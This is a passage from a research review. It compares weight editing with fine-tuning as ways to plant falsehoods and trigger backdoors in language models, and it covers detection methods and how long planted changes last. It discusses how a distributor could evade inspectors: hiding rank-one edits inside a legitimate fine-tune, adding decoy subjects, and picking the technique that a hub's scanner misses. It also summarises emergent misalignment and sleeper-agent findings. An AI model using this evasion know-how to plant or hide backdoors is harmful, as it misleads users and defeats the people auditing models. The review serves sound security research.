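A fairer experiment would plant the same false fact twice, once with ROME and once by fine-tuning a single matrix on data that includes true statements about similar subjects. It would then test both models on subjects that neither procedure had seen. Fine-tuning would probably close much of the gap, but it might not close all of it, because training examples most directly protect what they cover, while ROME uses statistics from a huge sample of text. Until somebody runs this test, editing may still have an advantage in planting a single fact, but that advantage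 is unproven.

### Collapse and forgetting

Precision also depends on how often an edit goes badly wrong. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) showed that even one ROME edit could make a model collapse and perform badly on many unrelated tasks. Two later papers, *Rebuilding ROME* and *The Fall of ROME* (both 2024), traced these collapses to how researchers had implemented ROME.

ROME's formula divides the weight change by a measure of how strongly the subject's key overlaps with itself. The program mixed two versions of the key, one averaged over several random lead-ins and the other taken from the bare prompt. For most subjects the two are similar, so the mistake does no harm. But when the subject is the first word of the prompt, the bare key can differ a lot from the averaged one. The overlap is then close to zero, and dividing by it makes the weight change far too large. For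 example, if the overlap should be 1 but comes out as 0.02, the change is fifty times too large.

Using the averaged key throughout prevents the collapse, though the edit may then fail to take effect when the prompt begins with the subject. Single-edit collapse is therefore no longer a strong argument against editing as a threat.

Researchers have only partly solved the problem of forgetting after many edits. In Yang and colleagues' tests, AlphaEdit kept Llama-3-8B's general ability nearly intact through 3,000 edits, but the same number of edits wrecked Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Forgetting hardly matters to someone planting one falsehood, but a propagandist who wants the model to give a consistently false account of a war might need hundreds of edits, and would be better off fine-tuning.

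### Edited backdoors that lapse into refusal

When a safety-trained model with an edited backdoor starts refusing partway through an answer, the answer is useless to the attacker and might make a user wonder what the model was doing.

DualEdit reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. On one set of harmful prompts, a backdoor edited into Llama-3.1-8B with ROME worked 71% of the time, but 42% of answers began by agreeing and later turned towards refusal or qualification. (The two groups can overlap.) With DualEdit, the backdoor worked 88% of the time and such reversals fell to 28%. Without the trigger, the model complied with 20% of the prompts, down from 34% before the edit, so the edit had not made it more permissive in general.

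DualEdit's side effects differed between models. The average score on seven general tests rose slightly for Llama-2-7B, but fell by 1.9 points for Llama-3.1-8B and by 3.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen's score on a set of difficult school science questions fell by 7 points, which a careful buyer could detect by running the public test. The DualEdit paper describes the damage as much smaller than that caused by fine-tuned backdoors, but its main experiments compare DualEdit only with other editing attacks. Boisvert and colleagues used fine-tuning to put backdoors in agents, and the poisoned agents did their ordinary work about as well as clean ones.

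*Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) makes a more useful set of comparisons. It compares the success and stealth of SteerEdit, another editing attack, with those of ROME, DualEdit and a backdoor trained by supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning recipe came from a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues of whether backdoors survive safety training. An attacker who cares most about side effects would probably train differently, with more data to preserve normal behaviour, so a comparison with this one recipe can't show that editing is more precise than fine-tuning in general.

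### Planted facts that don't reach their conclusions

An edit can also be too narrow for the attacker's purposes. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France. Mao and colleagues tested this with questions that combine two or more facts, at least one of which they had altered. On Llama-3-8B, ROME successfully planted every individual fact, but the share of combined questions that the model answered consistently with the false fact rose only from 15.6% to 21.0%. With MEMIT, it rose from 15.0% to 16.1%.

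Plausible changes seemed to spread further. When the edits reflected real events, such as a country's change of leader, Llama-3-8B answered 46% of the combined questions correctly after editing with ROME. Mao and colleagues conclude that models accept new facts more easily when they fit the way the world changes. But the model could also have learned some of these facts in its original training, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

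In *Believe It or Not*, the most thorough study of depth, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared editing directly with fine-tuning. They planted 24 false facts in Llama-3.3-70B, one at a time. Some were believable, such as a golfer's refusal to join a rival league, and others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They used AlphaEdit for the editing. To fine-tune, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated the false fact as true, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. They then trained a LoRA on a mix of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

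They tested whether the models would act on the false facts. One planted fact was that cakes should bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A model that had absorbed it should use 450°F when it writes code for a smart oven, and should allow for the higher temperature when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. The models trained on documents usually applied the facts in this way, except for the most absurd ones. The edited models often reproduced one aspect of a fact but did not connect it coherently to related facts.

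Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the models would keep to the planted facts when challenged. They told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, and they had a second model argue against the planted fact for four turns. The edited models abandoned the false fact, while the models trained on documents mostly kept to it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. The document-trained models were not always consistent, though. The one trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

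The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which was designed for single statements. Slocum and colleagues wanted to plant detailed stories, so they broke each one into short claims and edited those into the model. An attacker who needs only one wrong answer to one question would have an easier task. But chatbot users ask follow-up questions, and a student may well notice if PoisonGPT's imagined history tutor puts Gagarin on the moon and then describes Armstrong's first steps there.

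Deep changes can also be imprecise. Without precautions, the models trained on documents brought up the planted fact in answers to unrelated questions, which would quickly expose a malicious distributor. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by mixing in the ordinary web pages and by starting every false document with a marker that the model did not learn to produce. The distributor can take the same precautions, but the procedure uses 80,000 documents, many more than a small LoRA run needs. He has to choose between a narrow edit that follow-up questions may expose and a larger training job that makes the falsehood more convincing.

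### Misbehaviour outside the training task

Fine-tuning can also expose an attacker by changing the model's behaviour in areas unrelated to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers, including some that said AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code.

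A distributor who fine-tunes a model to always write insecure code risks making it behave alarmingly in ordinary conversation. This effect is the strongest evidence that a narrow fine-tune can have wide side effects, and adding examples that preserve the model's factual knowledge might not prevent it. Editing isn't clearly more precise, since single edits have also spread bias and unethical answers to other topics. Nobody seems to have planted the same bad behaviour with both techniques and compared how far it spread.

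The risk is smaller for backdoors. When Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger was present, its broader misbehaviour, such as hostile answers, also appeared only with the trigger. Someone who tested the model without knowing the trigger would have seen neither.

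## Whether an edited model is harder to detect than a fine-tuned one

A malicious distributor who has planted a falsehood or a trigger still has to get it past whoever examines the model. Papers on model editing often call edits stealthy, but this can mean passing any one of three tests. A recipient can run the model on ordinary benchmarks, compare its weights with those of the unmodified original (the reference model), or, without a reference, search the model's files for signs of tampering. A change that passes one test may fail another, so we need to compare editing with fine-tuning on each.

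### Ordinary benchmarks

Lazarus, a Microsoft Research backdoor that a coding agent helped to find, is the best recent evidence that an edited model can pass benchmarks. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) edited open-weight models that run commands on a user's computer as agents. When a trigger appears, the edited model is meant to write a command the attacker chose. Even a short command can do great damage, because the agent runs it with all the user's permissions.

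One edit to Nvidia's Nemotron-Terminal-8B changed 7 of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer. It needed only 23 trajectories (records of the model working on a task), 7 of which contained the trigger. The edited model then predicted the attacker's full command in at least 98.8% of the test trajectories with the trigger and in none of the about 2,100 without it. That result is still compatible with a true rate of one in 700 without the trigger, so a heavily used agent might eventually reveal the edit by predicting the command when the trigger is absent.

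On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the attack worked only 51% of the time with the same number of trajectories, but 84% of the time with 2,393. All of these rates come from recorded situations in which the researchers supplied the earlier words of the command and checked whether the model predicted the next one, so an agent working freely might behave differently.

Zeng and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6-27B on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The table gives the percentage of problems and tasks solved on the first attempt, with no trigger present.

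| Test | Unedited | Edited, trigger in the user's request | Edited, trigger met during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 61.7 | 57.5 | 60.4 |
| AIME 2026 | 65.8 | 65.4 | 65.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.6 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The drop on Terminal-Bench is 4 tasks out of 88, with one attempt at each, and could easily be due to chance. A buyer who noticed it would have little reason to suspect a backdoor.

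The main experiments compare Lazarus with clean models and with a simpler version of itself, but not with a fine-tuned backdoor. They show that an edited model can pass these benchmarks, but they don't show that a fine-tuned one would fail. Boisvert and colleagues' poisoned agents, and the models in which Chen, Huang and colleagues planted a falsehood by fine-tuning, suggest that a fine-tuned model would often pass too.

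An edited backdoor might be harder to detect than a fine-tuned one when a tester accidentally enters something close to the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoors into many models and found that parts of a trigger often worked as well as the whole. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. An edited backdoor could require a closer match, and Sutton and colleagues designed theirs to respond to one exact prompt. But Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that extra training could also make a fine-tuned trigger more specific, and they found that some models already responded much less to partial triggers than others.

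### Comparison with a reference model

If a distributor claims that his model is an exact copy of a well-known one, an inspector can easily check by comparing the files' hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from their contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so this check would have exposed PoisonGPT whether its makers had edited the model or fine-tuned it. The choice of technique matters only if the distributor offers an innocent explanation for the difference, usually that he fine-tuned the model. The inspector then has to judge whether the difference fits that explanation.

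An edit on its own would be hard to pass off as training on a large news collection. If the inspector subtracts the reference model's weights from those of a suspect model with a ROME edit, the difference is zero everywhere except in one matrix, where it has rank one. Full fine-tuning normally leaves small differences in nearly every matrix. A merged LoRA also leaves low-rank differences, but people usually apply LoRA to many layers.

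The difference can also reveal what the edit was about. In the two-dimensional example used earlier to explain ROME, W was the identity matrix and the edited matrix had the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). Subtracting W from the edited matrix leaves the rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Both are multiples of (1, 0), the key k that the edit used.

When C, the matrix of ordinary key statistics, is not the identity, the rows are multiples of C⁻¹k instead. If the off-diagonal entries of C are 0.5, the rows are multiples of (1, −0.5). Multiplying (1, −0.5) by C gives (0.75, 0), which again points in the direction of k. In a real model, the key comes from the name of the edited subject, so the inspector can look for names whose keys point the same way.

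Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, turned this into a method that also works on batches of edits. They present it as an attack on privacy. If a company edits a model to erase someone's personal details, anyone with both the original and edited models may be able to work out whose details were erased. They also point out that auditors could use it to check what an update was for.

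For a batch edited with MEMIT, the rank of the difference normally equals the number of edited facts. Multiplying the difference by C and decomposing the result gives the space that contains all of their keys. Sun and colleagues then take a list of candidate subjects, compute a key k for each from the unedited model, and score it:

ρ = ‖Vᵀk‖ / ‖k‖

The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the recovered space, and the double bars denote a vector's length. The score is 1 if the candidate's key lies in the space and 0 if the key is perpendicular to the space. If the rank indicates 100 edits, the 100 highest-scoring candidates are the predicted subjects.

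The tests used three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, edited with MEMIT and AlphaEdit in batches of 10 to 100 facts. Comparing the weights of the two versions of each model found between 93% and 100% of the edited subjects on average. Comparing their outputs instead worked much less well on some models. With 100 AlphaEdit edits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it found fewer than half of the subjects, while comparing the weights found 99%.

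A further step is to look for the prompt behind each edit by checking where the edited model has become much more certain of its answer. On CounterFact, the top guess was right about half the time, and the correct prompt was among the top twenty guesses at least 94% of the time.

The inspector needs a list that includes the edited subject. That seems feasible for a falsehood about a politician or a large company, but a backdoor's trigger may be a string that nobody would think to list. A distributor could also disguise the subject. To protect privacy, Sun and colleagues mixed the keys of unrelated decoy subjects into the edit. For a batch of 100 MEMIT edits, this pushed the true subjects' average rank among the candidates from about 51, nearly the best possible, to 394. The edits still took effect 96% of the time.

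Decoys hide the subject of an edit better than they hide the fact that an edit was made. The disguised change has no higher rank than the original one, so an inspector with the right reference would still see a low-rank change to a few matrices. If the distributor claimed to have fine-tuned the whole model, that finding alone would justify rejecting it.

### Reading a trigger from a fine-tuned model

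Fine-tuned backdoors also leave traces that an inspector can detect by comparing the model with a reference model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to recover triggers from fine-tuned models without running them. The method assumes that a model trained to respond to a particular token must have unusually large changes in the matrices that process that token. Khilar subtracts the reference model's weights from the suspect model's, measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary, and ranks the tokens by that strength.

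The raw ranking is useless, because any two fine-tunes of the same model tend to affect the same tokens. The scores of two clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore trains several clean fine-tunes and computes a standard score for each token:

z = (σ − μ) / s

where σ is the suspect's raw score, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation for that token among the clean models. On two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. SmolLM2 has 49,152 tokens in its vocabulary, so a lucky guess is very unlikely.

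An attacker who knows the test can defeat it. When Khilar trained backdoors with a penalty on the trigger's raw score, the method no longer identified the trigger, and the backdoors worked as well as before. The experiment was small, with two trigger designs, and the trigger still ranked first in some individual parts of the model. The larger uncertainty is whether the method works on models of useful size. Khilar cites a detector that perfectly separated poisoned LoRA adapters from clean ones in a 1.5-billion-parameter model but scored only 0.65 for a 7-billion-parameter model (0.5 is chance).

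Comparing a model with a reference can expose either technique, but an edit to an otherwise unchanged model is much easier to spot than fine-tuning. The inspector can see that only one or a few matrices have changed, without needing clean fine-tunes for calibration or a statistical test. Changing so few weights therefore makes an edit easier to detect by this method, contrary to Youssef and colleagues' position paper, which argues that it makes editing hard to detect.

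### Edits hidden within an honest fine-tune

A malicious distributor can remove this disadvantage by fine-tuning the model for a legitimate purpose and then editing it. Everyone else can compare the result only with the original model, so the difference they compute includes the fine-tuning changes as well as the edit. Sun and colleagues assume that the inspector has the weights from immediately before the edit, but here only the distributor would have them.

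A rank-one edit may still stand out among the changes made by a fine-tune. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into rank-one components, ordered from strongest to weakest. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If a fine-tune altered a 4,096 × 14,336 matrix purely at random, the change would be spread over 4,096 components, and the strongest would be only about 2.4% of the size of the whole change. A rank-one edit 5% as large as the whole change would therefore be easy to see.

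Real fine-tuning is less random and has strong directions of its own, which makes an edit easier to hide. A merged rank-16 LoRA, the extreme case, has at most 16 components, so the strongest must have at least a quarter of the total size (Frobenius norm). An edit with 5% of the total would not stand out by its size, although it might show up as an unexpected seventeenth component.

Zeng and colleagues recommend that model hubs compare each model with its declared base, because fine-tuning changes weights broadly while a backdoor like Lazarus changes a few vectors a lot. The advice is sensible, but their detection experiments did not use a base model for reference, so they do not show how well the comparison works when the rest of the model has also changed.

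Khilar provides indirect evidence that other changes can hide a backdoor. In one experiment, the backdoor was in layers the test did not read, and the layers it did read had random changes of a normal size. The test missed the backdoor in all eight models, and all eight backdoors still worked. But the backdoors were trained rather than edited in, and the random changes were artificial noise, so the result only suggests that benign fine-tuning could hide an edit.

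Fine-tuning provides the cover, and a distributor who is already training the model could train the backdoor into it too. Editing would help him only if the edit were harder to detect than a trained backdoor. That seems likely for at least one test. Khilar's method examines the matrices that bring a token's vector into each layer, whereas ROME changes the down-projection, which carries the result out. The test would therefore miss a ROME edit added to an otherwise harmless fine-tune. An inspector could also examine the down-projections, but would need a different method.

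### Inspection without a reference

Sometimes the inspector has no reference model to compare against. A company may release a model without revealing which model it started from, or an employee may have altered private weights before anyone else had a copy. The inspector then has to find something suspicious in the model itself.

In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the planted answer from an edited matrix, without the original matrix or the prompt. They made hundreds of single edits, then trained another part of the model to output each planted answer when they inserted the matching edited matrix. The table shows how often this worked on new edits.

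| Editor | Model | Planted answer recovered |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 99% |
| ROME | Llama-3-8B | 96% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 91% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 91% |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 66% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 2% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-3-8B | 3% |

The method depends on the original model more than it appears to. Its 600 training examples were edits to the same model, and an inspector with a clean copy to edit could instead find the changes by subtracting its weights from the suspect model's. The method also doesn't work against AlphaEdit, which Youssef and colleagues think leaves the planted answer less prominent in the weights.

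Their method for undoing edits needs no training and no clean copy of the model. They reasoned that an edit strong enough to override a fact should appear among the edited matrix's strongest components, so they removed those components. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest component closely matched the ROME edit, and removing the top 11 restored the original answer 94.5% of the time. The same approach restored up to 80% of answers in Llama-3-8B and 63% in Qwen2.5-7B. With AlphaEdit on Llama-3-8B, the best result was 64% and required removing 2,162 of each edited matrix's 4,096 components.

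This also suggests a way to tell edited models from unedited ones. When Youssef and colleagues removed between 0 and 15 of the strongest components and had the model continue ordinary text, models edited with ROME changed their output more often than unedited models did. GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 different continuations if edited and 1.37 if not. For Llama-3-8B, the averages were closer, at 1.84 and 1.36. The researchers report no false-positive rate, so it is hard to say how useful the test would be in practice.

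### Detecting Lazarus

Zeng and colleagues measured how often their detector raises false alarms. They assembled 114 models edited with Lazarus and 103 unedited public models, and looked for neurons with unusual weights in the final layer. Their detector combines five such measurements into one probability that a model has been edited. They also gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 one model at a time, with up to two hours to inspect it and no information about the attack.

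| Inspector | Edited models flagged | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical detector | 32 of 35 (91.4%) | 3 of 31 (9.7%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 (72.8%) | 1 of 103 (1.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 (56.1%) | 2 of 103 (1.9%) |

The detector's figures cover only the models that Zeng and colleagues held out for testing, because they trained it on the rest. Astra wrongly flagged the fewest clean models, but it gave no verdict on the other 102. Opus labeled 96 of the clean models as clean, but it also labeled 47 of the edited ones as clean.

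The detector probably had an easier task than it would have on a public hub. All 114 edited models were versions of three base models, and the training and test sets came from the same collection. The test therefore provides little evidence about other kinds of edit, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. With only 31 clean models in the test, the actual false-positive rate could be between about 3% and 25%.

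Even the measured rate would cause trouble on a large hub, because edited models are presumably rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that a hub hosts 100,000 models and that 10 of them contain an edit of this kind. The detector would find about 9 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 9,700 of the others. The chance that a flagged model really contained an edit would be

(0.914 × 10) / (0.914 × 10 + 0.097 × 99,990) ≈ 0.0009

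or less than one in a thousand. Astra would do better on the same hub, finding about 7 edited models and wrongly flagging about 970, but at two hours per model the audits could take up to 200,000 hours.

The same detector could be useful to someone who already has reason to suspect a particular model. If a company thought there was a 10% chance that the model contained such an edit, a positive result would raise that to about 51%. That would be enough to justify a closer inspection, though not to conclude that the model had been edited.

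### Microsoft's scanner for fine-tuned backdoors

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner for backdoors that attackers insert by fine-tuning, and Microsoft announced it in February 2026. Like the Lazarus detector, it needs no reference model, but it does run the suspect model. It relies on language models memorising some of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave each suspect model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collected 510 outputs. Backdoored models often reproduced the poisoned training examples, including the trigger.

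The scanner searches these outputs for recurring strings and scores each one as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to make the model's output more predictable and very different from its normal answer. It also changes the model's attention, so that tokens in the rest of the prompt attend little to the trigger. The scanner then tests the ten highest-scoring strings and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

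Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few tested, its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 20%. Like the Lazarus detector, it has not been shown to be accurate enough to search an entire hub. Microsoft says it works best on backdoors with a fixed output, may miss other types, and should be only part of a wider defence.

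An edited backdoor might well escape this scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker used supervised fine-tuning, and they report no results for edited models. A ROME edit stores one key and one value, so the model has no set of poisoned examples to memorise. Without leaked examples, the scanner would have no good candidate triggers to score, even if it could easily identify the right one by testing it.

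Lazarus should be particularly hard for the scanner to find. The edit is in the model's last feed-forward network, after all of the attention layers, so adding the trigger to a prompt produces exactly the same attention pattern as in the unedited model. The scanner could detect the edit only through changes in the output. Severi and Bullwinkel worked on both projects, but the main Lazarus experiments do not include running the scanner on the edited models, which would be a simple way to find out whether it misses them.

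In theory, directly constructed backdoors could also be harder to find than trained ones. Khilar cites cryptographic proofs that an attacker who constructs the weights of certain networks can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspector, even one who can see every weight. By contrast, Khilar cites an argument that an inspector with the weights can reconstruct any trigger a model learned from poisoned data. But the proofs apply to particular constructions, including simple two-layer networks and image models. ROME and Lazarus have no such guarantee, and both leave traces that researchers can already find.

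For now, a distributor's main advantage is that each detector suits one technique. The Lazarus detector looks for a few abnormal neurons in one layer, so it would probably miss a fine-tuned backdoor spread across the model. Microsoft's scanner looks for memorised training examples, which an edit may not leave. If a hub used only Microsoft's scanner, a distributor who knew this would have a good reason to edit the model, even if he already knew how to fine-tune it cheaply. Also checking for edits would remove much of that advantage but raise more false alarms.

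## Whether the change survives later training and conversion

Someone who changes a model to misuse it himself controls what happens to it afterwards, and he can repeat the change if it wears off. A malicious distributor loses that control as soon as somebody downloads the model. The recipient may fine-tune it for another task, quantize it (store the weights at lower numerical precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware), or merge it with another model by combining their weights. Any of these steps could remove the planted behaviour by accident, even if the recipient suspects nothing.

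### Edited facts after ordinary fine-tuning

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test of whether edits survive later training. They used MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND to edit between 100 and 10,000 facts into GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then fine-tuned the edited models on commonsense questions or on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. For this they used full fine-tuning, LoRA, or DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of weights separately. Including controls, they tested 254 configurations.

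The table shows how often the models gave the new answer for the smallest batch, 100 zsRE facts, before and after training on the commonsense questions.

| Editor and model | Before (%) | After LoRA (%) | After full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 80.0 | 58.4 | 81.2 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 99.1 | 88.8 | 98.0 |
| MEMIT, Llama-2-7B | 86.0 | 76.3 | 22.7 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 97.2 | 67.8 | 18.0 |
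| AlphaEdit, GPT-J | 99.3 | 84.7 | 98.5 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama-2-7B | 93.3 | 58.0 | 21.8 |

LoRA weakened the edits in every row. Full fine-tuning barely affected the edits in three rows and removed most of them in the other three, so its average effect is a poor predictor for any particular model. Larger batches of edits usually lost more. With 10,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-J, LoRA cut the success rate from 97% to 67%.

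Cheng and colleagues also counted how many successful edits turned into failures, but these counts are not always consistent with the reported success rates. With 10,000 AlphaEdit edits in GPT-J, fine-tuning with DoRA lowered the success rate by 66 points, yet the paper lists no edits as having failed. The general finding that fine-tuning often weakens edits is therefore more reliable than any single figure.

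Later training can undo an edit in more than one way. An edit makes the matrix W′ send the subject's key k to the value v. Suppose training then changes the matrix by D, and also changes earlier layers so that the subject now arrives with the key k + e. The layer's output becomes

(W′ + D)(k + e) = v + Dk + W′e + De

The term W′e can spoil the edit even if training leaves the edited matrix unchanged (D = 0). In the earlier two-dimensional example, W′ had the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1) and sent (1, 0) to (0, 1). If training moves the key to (0.7, −0.3), the output shrinks to (0, 0.4). Training can also change how later layers respond to v.

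This helps to explain why Cheng and colleagues lost some edits even when they fine-tuned only the layers that the editor had not touched. They had expected the edits to survive. For 100 AlphaEdit edits in Llama-2-7B, success on CounterFact fell from 96% to 72%. Fine-tuning only the edited layers lowered it to 66%.

AlphaEdit's edits generally decayed more than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit writes in directions that ordinary text hardly uses, so training can overwrite the edits without raising the training loss. But gradients are built from the keys in the training text, so training should change the weights little in those directions. LoRA may disturb them anyway, because its matrix A starts with random values.

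To remove covert edits, Cheng and colleagues recommend fine-tuning only the edited layers, or only the unedited layers if the user cares more about performance on the new task. They report that 98% of the 100 edits still worked after all layers were trained, which would make selective training much more effective. However, their main table lists between 48% and 66% for what appears to be the same all-layer test, and 98% under GPT-2 XL, so the advantage of selective training is doubtful. Training only the edited layers also lowered the new-task score by about 16 points, and selective training left far more planted answers in place than the 20% that the unedited model scored. A defender who knows which layers were edited has probably compared the model with a reference, and could use the reference instead.

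Fine-tuning can erase an edit without restoring the correct answer. In one example, an edit had changed the city where an artist worked from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered London. The edits that survived tended to have common words as their answers, such as "English" or "piano". That pattern comes from examples inspected by hand, but if it holds, a distributor could make a false edit more likely to survive by choosing one with a common word as its answer.

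### Why BadEdit's backdoor lasted longer

BadEdit, the editing attack that needs only 15 examples, seems to contradict these results. Li and colleagues fully fine-tuned their backdoored models for three passes, either on clean data from the attacked task or on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. The table gives the attack success rate before and after fine-tuning.

| What the trigger causes | Later training | GPT-2 XL (%) | GPT-J (%) |
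|---|---|---|---|
| Labels a film review negative | Clean reviews | 100 → 100 | 100 → 89.3 |
| Labels a news article as sport | Clean articles | 99.9 → 99.9 | 100 → 85.1 |
| Gives someone's mother tongue as Hungarian | Alpaca | 99.8 → 99.9 | 99.9 → 99.8 |
| Gives a negative opinion | Alpaca | 96.4 → 82.5 | 96.9 → 84.4 |

Much of the contradiction disappears when we compare the same models and the same kind of training. BadEdit computes its changes with MEMIT's formula, and Cheng and colleagues also found that MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J survived full fine-tuning almost intact. The heavy losses came with LoRA, AlphaEdit and Llama-2-7B. Li and colleagues planted backdoors in Llama-2 too, but their persistence results cover only GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

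Whether a change survives probably also depends on what kind of change it is. BadEdit's trigger was a rare string, which Li and colleagues chose partly because clean training data would be unlikely to contain it. All 15 examples pushed the model towards the same output, so the backdoor could survive some damage to any one of them. In the fact-editing tests, by contrast, at least a hundred facts with different answers shared the same few matrices.

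The measures also differ. A backdoor for film reviews only has to make the model choose one of two labels, and a weakened edit may still do that, whereas on zsRE the model has to generate the new answer. When BadEdit's target was a written opinion instead of a label, its success rate fell by about 13 points.

Later training in the film-review study made three passes through the full set of clean reviews, about 200,000 examples in total, so a lack of later training does not seem to explain the result. But neither study reports how far the later training moved the weights, which would be a better basis for comparison than the number of examples.

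Li and colleagues' fine-tuned backdoors did much worse under the same later training. The simplest one fell from 74% to 22% on film reviews in GPT-2 XL, and from 95% to zero in GPT-J. But these backdoors were trained on only 15 examples, the same ones BadEdit used, and the persistence results don't include the much stronger versions trained on the full data set.

### Trained backdoors after further training

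*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) is the standard reference on trained backdoors. According to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), some of the study's backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to provoke the bad behaviour. Adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their trigger more accurately. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that one model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities into code after safety training than before, possibly by chance or because it had become a better programmer.

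More recent results are mixed. Boisvert and colleagues' poisoned agents kept their backdoors through clean fine-tuning. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a trained backdoor that makes a model reveal its operator's hidden instructions when the input meets a length condition. After fine-tuning on news classification, the backdoor worked only about 40% of the time. The model classified news about as well as one that had never had a backdoor, so a recipient would have seen nothing wrong.

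The 2026 survey of fine-tuning security by Li and colleagues shows that a backdoor's survival can depend heavily on the model. They trained backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests after a Shakespearean quotation, then trained the models again on 50 examples of refusals. The backdoor's success rate fell from 56% to 6% in an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. It rose from 64% to 72% in the version without instruction tuning, and from 82% to 88% in an instruction-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters. With only 50 test requests, these small rises could easily be noise, but the backdoors clearly survived in those two models.

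Huang and colleagues tested a more deliberate defence on Qwen3-8B. The defender, who does not know the attacker's trigger, trains a second backdoor into the model with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. In 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In other cases the original survived wholly or partly, or its trigger now set off the second backdoor's action. The second step removed nearly all the backdoors that remained. This result is more encouraging for defenders than *Sleeper Agents*, but few recipients would do this to a model they trusted, so it is little evidence of what ordinary fine-tuning would do.

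*Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that stays nearly inactive until the victim's own fine-tuning strengthens it, so some attackers may not need to protect a backdoor against later training.

### Quantization and merging

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values. With b bits and weights covering a range R, the gap between neighbouring values is

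q = R / (2ᵇ − 1)

so the gap at 4 bits is 17 times as wide as at 8 bits. *CACHE-UK* (2026), which proposes an editor for quantized models in finance, argues that a rank-one edit disappears if all its entries are smaller than this gap.

Rounding can preserve the average change an edit makes, even when that change is smaller than the gap between allowed values. Suppose the gap is 1 and an edit adds 0.1 to every weight. A weight of 0.2 becomes 0.3 and still rounds to 0, but a weight of 0.45 becomes 0.55 and now rounds to 1. If the weights are spread evenly between the allowed values, about one in ten will move by a full step, so the average change is still 0.1. Because the layer adds up thousands of such entries, much of the edit should get through, though with more noise.

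Few papers measure this. *CACHE-UK* reports that in 4-bit models, existing editors succeeded almost perfectly on the original prompts but on only 12% to 22% of rewordings. These edits appear to have been made to models that were already quantized, whereas a distributor would edit first and leave the quantization to others. *LadderEdit* (2026) stored 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B as LoRA adapters, and their average score fell only from 0.94 to 0.93 when the adapters were reduced from 16 bits to 8. But it compressed only the adapters, so the result may not apply to an edit merged into the model. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) combines editing with quantization and pruning, which removes parts of a network, but it covers how interventions on a model interact, not hidden backdoors.

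For merging, the arithmetic gives a rough idea. If someone averages an edited matrix with the original, the result is

½(W + W′) = W + ½L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

which is the original plus half the edit. In the two-dimensional example, the key now goes to (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the old output and the planted one. Whether the model still gives the planted answer depends on how strongly the edit favoured it. Averaging also halves a merged LoRA, so this calculation gives neither technique an advantage. A backdoor spread over many layers might respond differently, and none of the persistence experiments described here tested merging.

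### Both techniques under the same later training

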